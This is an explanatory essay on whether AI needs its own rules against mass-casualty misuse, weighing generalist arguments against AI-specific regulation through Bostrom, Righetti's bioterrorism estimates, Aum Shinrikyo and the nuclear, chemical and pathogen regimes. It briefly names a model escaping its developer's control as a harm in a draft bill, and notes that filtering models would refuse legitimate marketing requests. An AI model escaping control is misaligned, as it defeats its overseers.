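# Is AI-specific governance justified for mass-casualty misuse, given other dual-use technologies?

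## What is the disagreement about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both beneficial and seriously harmful uses. Lorries are also dual-use, since they carry groceries but attackers have driven them into crowds. Such an attack is a simple example of mass-casualty misuse, the deliberate use of a technology to kill or injure many people, though each law or study sets its own number for "many". People worry that an AI model able to help a biologist develop a vaccine could also help someone else develop a pathogen, and governments are deciding whether that possibility calls for rules on AI itself.

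AI-specific governance means binding rules on those who build, release or host AI models, imposed because of what the models can do. It is like requiring car makers to fit working brakes, rather than setting speed limits for drivers. Generalists would rather address mass-casualty misuse by regulating dangerous materials and acts and by strengthening defences, whatever technology assisted the attacker. Murder law similarly applies whether the killer used a kitchen knife or a car.

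### The exchange of May 2026

In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan framed the recent debate with *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight Institute. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, and argues that it may be transformative but is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policy. A year later, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) praised the essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, then asked what follows if it is wrong.

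Thompson accepts that AI's effects on jobs and growth have so far looked like those of an ordinary technology, but he is much more worried about its dangers. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he thinks AI is abnormal because even its developers don't foresee the risks that emerge, and concludes that governments may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan answered the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, written for the Knight Institute. They agree that people will misuse AI, but they think better defences across society can deal with the danger. They also think restrictions on what companies release would be burdensome and would delay the danger by a few months at most.

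In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that they did not use "normal" to trivialise the work of adapting to AI, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. Their calm about jobs and their calm about weapons have different sources. Their economic argument is that change will be slow because companies take years to reorganise around a new tool. As they point out, an attacker doesn't need to reorganise anything, so slow economic change is no evidence of safety from attack. Their argument about misuse depends instead on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability, and on how much society invests in defence.

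The exchange also did not settle which rules were in dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that Thompson never specifies the restrictions he has in mind, and they acknowledge that the measures they criticise are their own inference about what his view would require. They count a measure as more extraordinary if, for instance, it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated. The stakes are high on both sides. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes security hawks who find the spread of AI capability intolerable because it will empower the state's enemies, and many other people who find the likely government response almost as bad.

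### The generalist argument, step by step

Stripped to its bones, the generalist argument runs as follows:

1. Many technologies widen access to the means of mass harm.
2. AI is one of them.
3. Governments best govern such harms at the materials an attacker needs, the acts themselves and society's defences.
4. So AI needs no rules of its own.

People with quite different views on AI support the first premise. Nielsen (2024) treats the growing power to damage the world as a recurring problem of science, and lists genetic engineering, nanotechnology and geoengineering alongside artificial superintelligence. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and wants much stricter rules on AI, accepts something close to this premise. He writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that every new technology or product has both beneficial and harmful uses.

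The second premise is less trivial than it looks, because "one of them" implies that AI is similar to the other technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan expect bioterrorists to find some use for language models, as people in most fields do. But they think this makes bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about bioweapons is already widely available online. Someone who thinks AI helps an attacker more than a search engine does will object to this premise, before the argument reaches regulation.

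Kapoor and Narayanan support the third premise by arguing that a model lacks the context to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If a criminal asks a model for a persuasive email, the same email could serve an honest marketing campaign or a phishing attack (a message that tricks someone into giving up a password). The difference lies in the criminal's plan, and the model has no access to that plan. A model strict enough to refuse the criminal would therefore refuse the marketers as well. The defences that work against phishing apply after the email is written. They include spam filters, browser warnings and staff training, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the email. Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same reasoning to biology, where they would put the defences at procurement and screening.

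The fourth line is stronger than anything they defend. They do call it "highly counterproductive" to recast existing risks as AI risks and give priority to AI-specific measures. But they also support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI, reporting of adverse events and legal protection for whistleblowers, and at least the first of these is a rule aimed at developers. The step from the third line to the fourth also needs an unstated assumption, that a rule on AI would add too little to justify the burden it imposes once the other controls are in place. A person could believe that materials are the best place for controls and still want a second set on the model.

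### Is the risk real, is AI different, and does it need its own rule?

Arguments about AI and weapons often run these three questions together, so that evidence on one passes for an answer to another.

The two camps disagree less about whether the risk is real than their rhetoric suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan state that the risk of bioweapons is real. Amodei writes that it was already clear to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day be able to produce biological weapons that could threaten millions. Much of the doubt concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions don't fully convey, such as a baker's ability to tell by touch when dough is ready. If building a weapon depends heavily on such skill, an attacker with perfect instructions from a model may still be unable to build one.

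Whether AI's part in the risk differs from that of earlier technologies in kind or only in degree is a separate question. The usual measure of degree is marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. A second hardware shop on a street adds little risk of burglary, even if a burglar buys his crowbar there, because he could have bought one at the first shop. Researchers try to measure AI's contribution through uplift, the improvement in people's performance on a task when they have AI, compared with a control group such as one with internet access only. Claims of a difference in kind rest on other grounds, such as Thompson's point about unforeseen capabilities, or the prospect he describes of AI systems building better AI systems, whereas cars never improved themselves.

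The answer may also vary with the type of model:

- A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It is like this year's best phone, which will be an ordinary phone before long.
- A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data that predicts or designs proteins, genes or genomes. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word does something loosely similar with language.
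- An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are public, so that anyone can run and alter it. A restaurant can refuse to serve a customer, but once it has published the recipe it has no say over who cooks the dish or what they change.

Whether AI differs from other dual-use technologies in degree or in kind doesn't settle whether it should have a rule of its own. Many countries require a separate licence to drive a heavy lorry, even though it differs from a car mostly in degree. A difference in kind can also count against a special regime. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that AI is unlike nuclear weapons, which depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. They find no equivalent for AI, which they take as a reason to expect that attempts to contain it would keep weakening.

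The comparison with other dual-use technologies depends partly on control points. A control point is a step that an attacker must pass and that few enough parties supply for someone to monitor or block it, as pharmacies do for prescription medicines. In biology, the most often discussed control point is synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA or RNA to order check both the orders and the customers for signs of danger. Much of the disagreement over AI-specific governance is about whether a model's developer is also a control point, and for how long.

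The two broad strategies are nonproliferation and resilience, which can be combined. Nonproliferation means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading. Resilience is society's capacity to prevent, withstand and recover from an attack, wherever it comes from. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction between two approaches. The first is to influence which AI systems people develop and how they spread, and the second is to reduce the expected harm from a given level of spread. They present the second as a complement to the first, which they think becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

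The AI policy researcher Helen Toner links the two strategies with the term "adaptation buffer", which means the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous AI capability and its becoming widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she proposes making full use of these buffers to prepare, as a more realistic and less authoritarian strategy than trying to stop the spread.

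### Kinds of AI-specific rule, from light to heavy

"Rules on AI" covers very different measures that all target AI and, unlike a company's own promises, are binding. This matters because, as Amodei notes in *The Adolescence of Technology*, government action can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and who may be right.

Disclosure rules are the lightest form of AI-specific governance. They require developers to publish their safety procedures and the tests they run, and to report serious incidents. Amodei names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws of this kind that Anthropic supported. A pure disclosure rule doesn't require anyone to get permission before releasing a model.

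Mandatory testing goes further, because someone outside the company examines the model. An executive order that President Trump issued on 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary version, in which developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill of 10 November that would make review compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release, and the agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could assist serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would then generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, although they could go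 ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill therefore partly falls into the next category.

That category is the power to block a release, and how restrictive it is depends largely on who holds the power and what they must show. Anthropic's draft bill is narrow. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model and show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act, one of the bills in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model by emergency order on finding an "imminent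 catastrophic risk". The order could cover development and internal use as well as release. Senate negotiators have been working on a third version. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would combine a blocking power with a duty of care for AI firms and override state AI laws.

The heaviest measures are limits on open weights or computing power, because they can rule out whole classes of model before anyone has tested a particular one. The clearest example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which had not become law by November 2026. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives its threshold as 10²⁵ computing operations used in training. Above that threshold, developers could not train or modify a system until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. Some limits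 of this type are less sweeping. Kapoor and Narayanan consider American export controls on advanced chips modest, but see a general restriction on open-weight models as a step towards government control over what people may publish.

Most participants accept some of these rules and reject others. Kapoor and Narayanan favour transparency and oppose licensing. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei thought disclosure was the right rule, but he now wants compulsory third-party testing and a power to block. He would hold back more aggressive measures until the most powerful systems look less like aeroplanes and more like weaponisable nuclear material.

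## Is AI one more technology that lets small groups kill many people?

The generalist's first premise, that many technologies widen access to the means of mass harm, is older than the current argument about AI. In April 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. The Register (2000) reported that he worried most about destructive self-replication, in which harmful things copy themselves as germs do, and that he thought the new technologies more dangerous than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction.

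Joy's reason was that the old weapons needed things that were hard to get. A nuclear weapon takes rare material and protected information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to be large. He expected the new technologies to need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so the main obstacle for an attacker would be knowledge. He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", as quoted in Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology*, and suggested giving up whole areas of technology in response. Amodei read the essay when it came out and writes that it affected him profoundly, but he finds it too pessimistic and rejects that remedy.

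### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) generalises this kind of worry by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology.

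Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Szilard could have tried to keep the secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but physics students would have tried to guess the reason. Glass and metal are too common to confiscate. Sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city out of hatred, for ransom, or to see what would happen. Bostrom concludes we were lucky that nuclear weapons are hard to make.

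He calls this kind of danger a type-1 vulnerability. It exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a small minority of people will almost certainly devastate civilisation, given the way the world currently runs. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. "The way the world currently runs" is what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features:

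- States can't reliably stop an individual or small group from carrying out an illegal act.
- No body can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People have a wide range of motives.

The small minority comes from the last of these. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly for it. He thinks a large enough population will always include some of them.

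The more damage one use of a technology does, the harder the technology can be to use and still threaten civilisation. Suppose a semi-skilled team of five needs a year to build one small nuclear device. Bostrom thinks most cities would survive in that world. If the same team could, with the same effort, release a germ that kills billions, one success anywhere would be enough to destroy civilisation, and he thinks it would probably last only a few years. This is why discussion of small groups focuses mostly on biology, and why an estimate of how many people could carry out an attack is useful only once the attack is specified.

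Bostrom regards it as an open question whether a black ball exists, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that there is none.

His remedies have little to do with any particular technology. He sees limited promise in restricting invention or in changing people's motives. Halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, he argues, because the number of attackers needed for catastrophe could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. He thinks extremely effective preventive policing would work in general, with strong global governance to deal with states that refuse to do it. In his illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers investigate. The tag would work equally well against a bomb, a germ or a method nobody has thought of yet. He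 calculates that such a system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

Bostrom's general solution is generalist because it acts on dangerous conduct whatever the tool. But it is far more intrusive than anything Kapoor and Narayanan would accept, and Bostrom declines to say whether its benefits outweigh the danger of tyranny. Because generalist rules can be this intrusive, a person who fears surveillance might well prefer a rule on a few AI companies to one that makes everyone wear a camera. Amodei, who wants rules on AI companies, also warns that overreacting to AI-assisted terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. Bostrom lists narrower measures too, which for biology include vetting the staff of some laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers. These would offer only partial protection,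 and restrictions on materials fail altogether when the ingredients are already everywhere, as glass and batteries are.

### Hanson's doubts

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) admires Bostrom's work but doubts a trend that many people in technology take for granted. They believe that guns, germs, planes and hacking are letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage. Hanson had yet to see a data series showing this for any of those harms.

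The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that one person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg plotted a standard index of the lethality of weapons and found that it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed big support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

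Kelly's claim seems too strong to me, given airliners and nerve agents. But Hanson's demand for data is fair, and it weakens a premise that both sides of the AI debate tend to accept with little scrutiny.

 

The missing trend doesn't refute Bostrom, whose hypothesis concerns inventions that nobody has made yet. But it has an implication for AI that Hanson doesn't discuss. If small groups have gained little because powerful weapons need big teams, the key question is whether a new technology can replace part of the team. Unlike a better rifle, an AI model that answers technical questions might replace at least the members who contributed expertise.

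Hanson also suspects that policy built around very unlikely disasters will go wrong, because equally extreme scenarios can be used to argue for less government. He compares this to the lawyers' saying that bad cases make bad law. Past forecasts of terrorism give him some support. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recounts that after the attacks of the 1990s, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Experts surveyed by Senator Richard Lugar in 2005 put the chance of an attack with such weapons at 50 per cent over five years, but no terrorist has yet started an epidemic.

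### Multiplying motive by ability

Joy and Bostrom both rely on a simple piece of arithmetic:

expected attackers = population × share with the motive × share of those with the ability

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in a million wants to kill on a huge scale. A population of 100 million would then include 100 such people. If one in 10,000 of them has the ability, the expected number of attackers is 0.01. If a new technology raises that share to one in 100, the expected number rises a hundredfold, to 1, even though no more people want to kill and 99 of the 100 still can't do it.

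The figure of one in a million loosely follows a guess by Bostrom, who thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter.

Small annual chances also add up. If the chance of an attack in any one year is *p*, the chance of at least one attack in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 0.01 expected attackers a year, the chance is about 1 per cent in one year, nearly 10 per cent over a decade and about 40 per cent over fifty years. With one expected attacker a year, it is about 63 per cent in the first year and 95 per cent within three. These figures assume that each year is independent of the others. If the same 100 people stay motivated and the same 99 stay incapable, the cumulative chance rises much less over time.

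In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, estimates the chance that "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five, deliberately cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He puts the current chance at 0.15 per cent a year. He then supposes that AI makes an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates able to produce a complex virus in a laboratory, and helps them to plan an attack. Without further safeguards, the chance rises to about 1 per cent a year. Over thirty years, the chance would be roughly 26 per cent, compared with 4 per cent at the current rate.

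These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent a year, and the bottom of that range equals his central estimate for today. The six experts and five professional-standard forecasters who reviewed his work gave a slightly lower median, a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. Because the reviewers had all read his model, their agreement is only modest evidence that the model is right. His central estimates imply about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, nearly all from an event that doesn't happen in most years.

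### Are skilled people less likely to want mass murder?

The formula uses ability among the motivated, which may differ from ability in the population at large. Amodei adds to Joy's account in a January 2026 essay, arguing that ability and murderous motive may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers usually has none of these. Amodei fears that AI will break this correlation by giving the loner the ability of a trained virologist.

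To extend the illustrative numbers, suppose that one person in 1,000 in the general population has the ability, but only one in 10,000 of the motivated does, and that AI raises both shares to one in 100. The share rises tenfold in the general population and a hundredfold among the motivated. Without the correlation, the expected number of attackers would still have risen tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, so the danger doesn't depend on Amodei being right about the correlation. If he is right, we have been safer than the number of trained biologists would suggest, and AI would increase the danger more.

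Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which is evidence against a negative correlation between ability and the desire to kill many people. Amodei replies that this is what one would expect if attacks are difficult, because only capable people succeed at difficult things. His answer is reasonable, but it also means that a list of successful attackers can't confirm the correlation. He points instead to school shootings, which take little skill and which people with little skill do commit.

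Amodei's two main cases fit his theory only in part. The first is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic sect that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground in March 1995. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured, far more than the "hundreds" in Amodei's account. Before the attack, Aum had also built what Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, calls the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme unearthed to date. The programme failed, but Bleek finds that repeated failure did not dissuade the cult.

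Aum had motive, money and members with degrees. Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology at Kyoto University, worked on its biological weapons. Amodei calls him the cult's leader, but Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) describes him as its lead biological expert. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of the cult, attributed the biological program's failure to a difference between chemistry and biology. He said trained chemists can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". His team had unusually good evidence for a subject with so few cases. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that they interviewed key members of the cult, some of them on death row.

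People on both sides of the older debate about terrorism cite Aum. The group was rich and had a trained virologist, yet it couldn't make biological weapons work, which suggests that the barrier is high. But Aum also shows that a group can have both motive and scientific training, because it can recruit people with the skills its angriest members lack. Amodei's correlation therefore protects much less against groups than against loners. Aum's failure also suggests that formal education is a poor measure of ability. If the group lacked tacit knowledge, uplift experiments are needed to test whether AI can supply it.

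The second case is Bruce Ivins, a US biodefence researcher. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Investigators traced the anthrax to a single batch of spores that he had created and maintained (*FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation*, Harvard National Security Journal, 2010). Ivins died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case.

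If the Department is right, Ivins was one of the rare people who have both the skill and the motive. He already had the training, the laboratory and the spores, so a chatbot would have helped him little. Bostrom's proposal to vet and monitor laboratory staff fits Ivins's case much better than a rule on AI developers would. One such person among the many who worked with dangerous germs is consistent with Amodei's view that such people are rare, but it can't show that murderous people are rarer among those workers than elsewhere.

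Righetti puts the yearly chance that someone will try to make a virus for an attack at about 0.3 in a million among biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, 0.03 in a million among science and engineering graduates, and 0.01 in a million among everyone else. The most skilled are therefore thirty times as likely to try as the least skilled. This doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei, who is talking about the wish to kill rather than the decision to do it with a virus. Among people who want to kill, a biologist may be more likely than a mechanic to think of using a virus. If so, AI would have to change the mechanic's choice of weapon as well as his ability. Righetti allows for some of this by doubling the rate for the two less skilled groups in his AI scenario. Even then, the number of people able to engineer a virus rises about elevenfold in his model, while the chance of an epidemic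 rises only sevenfold, because the newly able are less inclined to try.

### People who could attack may choose not to

The objection that Amodei considers the best, and says he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that models might be useful to an attacker in principle without bad actors ever using them that way. A germ may infect the person who releases it, is hard to aim at anyone in particular, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. The work would also take months, even with an AI model explaining each step, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience.

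Righetti studied how long plotters persist, using past bomb plots, biological crimes, a survey of experts and forecasters, and, as a rough check, how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. His rule of thumb is that about half of plotters give up each time the required effort doubles. By that rule, of those willing to put in one month, about a third would last three months and 8 per cent a year. He acknowledges that diets are a weak guide to terrorism, but the bomb plots are more relevant, and his expert survey suggested even less persistence.

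A persistence rate of 8 per cent cuts the expected number of attackers in the illustrative example from 0.01 to 0.0008 before AI and from 1 to 0.08 after it. The objection therefore makes the absolute danger much smaller but doesn't change the hundredfold increase. This assumes that AI doesn't affect persistence. If a model shortened a year's work to three months, many people who now give up would persist. Righetti suggests that AI would need to help people who quit after three to six months to raise the overall success rate by much.

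Amodei calls reluctance "very flimsy protection". He argues that disturbed people's motives can change for no visible reason, and that ideological terrorists are often patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. Advances in biology may one day let attackers choose their victims by ancestry, which would create a new motive. And an attack on this scale has to happen only once. He would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become possible, but he thinks the risk across millions of people over several years is serious.

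In a footnote, he describes styles of murder as something like fads. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the following decades. He attributes the shift to murderers copying one another, not to technological change. This supports the objection, since it means that people neglect methods they have long had, but it also makes the neglect look temporary. Bostrom similarly expects that with easy nukes, the first attack would give other people the idea. If that is right, a long period without attacks is weak evidence about what would follow a first successful one.

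Amodei's argument that it only has to happen once is weaker than it sounds, because it would apply equally to any catastrophe with a probability above zero, including many that nobody proposes to regulate. His case depends on his judgement that the probability is substantial, which he bases on intuition about how many potential killers there are. The failed forecasts of the 1990s and 2000s were based on similar intuitions.

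### What changes if AI supplies the skill

Most of this reasoning applies equally to cheap laboratory equipment. The multiplication is the same for anything that enables more people to attack, and small chances build up over the years in the same way. The apocalyptic residual and the reluctance of potential killers are facts about people. So far, the generalist is right to treat AI as one of many such technologies.

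The broken correlation is different, because it depends on who gets the help. Cheap equipment saves everyone money, but it is most useful to people who already know how to use it, and on Amodei's account those are the people least likely to want mass murder. He expects AI to work more like technical support, taking a beginner through a long process and helping when something goes wrong. Textbooks and search engines teach beginners too, so the difference is one of degree, but it could matter a great deal because beginners far outnumber experts. Righetti estimates that the people with enough money to attempt an attack include about 150,000 laboratory biologists with doctorates, 20 million science and engineering graduates, and 200 million others. If another 1% of the last group became able to make a virus, that would be two million people.

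Numbers like that would also weaken some of the generalist's tools. Bostrom points out that at first only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory may be able to use a dangerous new technique, and that vetting them carefully could reduce the risk for a few years. Vetting works while few people can use the technique. An AI model that taught it to outsiders would shorten that period, since nobody can vet 200 million people. Controls on materials would still apply to everyone, however skilled, as long as the attack required something that a supplier could refuse to sell.

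## How have earlier dangerous technologies been governed?

Most dangerous technologies have needed rules of their own, which counts against the argument that AI needs none because it is one of many such technologies. Governments regulate uranium, the ingredients of nerve gas and the germs that cause plague, each with its own lists, licences and inspectors. They have also tried to control bomb recipes and encryption software, but in both cases they ended up with far less control than they first asked for.

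### Nuclear material

Nuclear power and nuclear weapons depend on the same materials. In 1965, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, acknowledged that peaceful nuclear technology is "closely coupled" with the production of material for weapons (opening document in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026). The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which countries began signing in 1968, is meant to allow nuclear power while preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

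Most of the duties in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA), fall on governments. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, and they must let the IAEA check all their uranium, plutonium and similar material. No party may supply such material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under inspection. A United Nations (2000) paper on the Zangger Committee, a group of supplier countries, describes this supply rule as vital to keeping nuclear trade peaceful. The treaty's preamble also refers to monitoring the flow of material "at certain strategic points", a description close to a definition of control points.

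The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts knowledge much less than nuclear material. It gives every party the right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes, and it requires inspectors to avoid hampering economic development. A country must therefore account for its uranium but can train any number of nuclear physicists.

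Nuclear inspections cost little compared with the harm they are meant to prevent. In 2024 the IAEA covered 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA put its regular operating budget for 2025 at €435.8 million, which also pays for work on subjects such as food safety. In their Knight Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan write that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken much more than inspections, including decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

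The IAEA concluded that Iran ran an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s. Attackers struck Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and by the following March the IAEA (2026) had gone more than eight months without access to Iran's declared stocks of enriched uranium. It could no longer give assurances that nobody had diverted them. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that its inspectors had stopped all work on the ground in Iran in February. At the same meeting, the European Union expressed alarm that the agency could pay for its operations only until mid-August, because more than half of its members had not paid their dues (*Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026).

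Even so, the long-run record is good. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and no terrorist group has acquired one. How much of this the NPT achieved is unclear. Some countries gave up weapons programmes because the United States protected them, or threatened to stop protecting them, and many never wanted a bomb. But because enriched uranium was scarce, diplomats had years to apply pressure. They would not have had that time if a bomb could be made from glass and batteries, as in Bostrom's thought experiment.

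Kapoor and Narayanan write that the nuclear regime, once built, didn't need rebuilding every few years, but they expect an AI regime to need constant repair. This slightly overstates the nuclear regime's stability. India's nuclear test in 1974 led suppliers to form a second group with tighter export rules, and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led the IAEA to seek wider inspection powers. Still, governments can manage two big repairs in thirty years.

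### Chemicals with everyday uses

Chemical weapons are harder to govern because their ingredients also go into plastics, inks and pesticides. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore applies its general ban to any toxic chemical, or ingredient for one, that somebody intends to use as a weapon. It also lists particular chemicals in three schedules, with the tightest limits on those that have little use outside weapons and the lightest on those that industry makes in bulk.

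The Chemical Weapons Convention places legal duties on governments, which in turn require companies to declare what they make above certain amounts and to admit inspectors. Close to 5,000 industrial sites are open to inspection, and before the pandemic inspectors visited about 240 a year. Most chemical companies only have to complete paperwork and host an occasional visit. Over 40 governments also coordinate export licences for weapons ingredients through the Australia Group, founded in 1985 after Iraq had built chemical weapons partly from goods that Western firms sold it.

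By July 2023, countries had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But Syria's government attacked its own people with nerve gas in 2013, shortly before joining the convention, and international investigators have since blamed it for attacks with chlorine. Chlorine isn't on the convention's lists of controlled chemicals, and inspectors could not keep track of it because it is used to purify drinking water all over the world. The convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so the chlorine attacks were illegal, but the ban did not make them harder to carry out.

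Lists of controlled chemicals also go out of date. After an attack in Salisbury in 2018 with a newer type of nerve agent, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to amend its lists for the first time. Domestic rules can lapse without continued political support. A US programme required sites holding dangerous quantities of some 300 chemicals to guard them against terrorists, until Congress let its legal authority expire in July 2023.

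### Pathogens in laboratories

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist in Ohio with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post. He had lied to the supplier about his laboratory, so prosecutors could charge him with fraud, but owning the bacteria was not a crime. Congress responded in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which required the federal health department to list dangerous pathogens, now known as select agents, and regulate their transfer.

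US rules on dangerous pathogens at first covered only shipments. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended them to possession and use. Laboratories that hold these pathogens must now register, keep inventories and accept inspections, and the FBI must clear each person with access. These requirements apply to scientists who have done nothing wrong, because someone else might misuse the same pathogens.

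Regulation has made research on dangerous pathogens more expensive. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues examined anthrax and Ebola research in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2010, and found that the cost of each published paper rose two- to fivefold after the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act. That figure probably overstates the laws' effect, because the government also increased biodefence funding sharply after 2001, and sudden increases in funding tend to produce fewer papers per dollar. The study also found that the total number of papers and researchers rose.

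It is much less clear whether the rules have prevented an attack. Nobody is known to have repeated Harris's deception on a large scale, but very few people have tried. If the Justice Department was right about Bruce Ivins, a man whose job gave him legitimate access to anthrax carried out the most lethal biological attack in modern American history. The government later added closer checks on people who work with the most dangerous agents. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that one of its laboratories had for years been sending live anthrax to other laboratories, believing the samples were dead.

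Pathogens are hard to control partly because they reproduce. Taking a few kilograms of plutonium from a store leaves a shortfall in the inventory, but a scientist can take a trace of bacteria from a flask without changing the inventory, then grow as much as he wants later. Most of the listed pathogens also occur in nature or in foreign laboratories, and made-to-order DNA offers a way to obtain them without going through a registered laboratory.

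### Bomb-making instructions

The controls described so far restrict physical items, but Congress considered restricting information after a bomb destroyed the federal building in Oklahoma City in April 1995. A recipe for a similar bomb was on the internet within hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed punishing people who spread such recipes.

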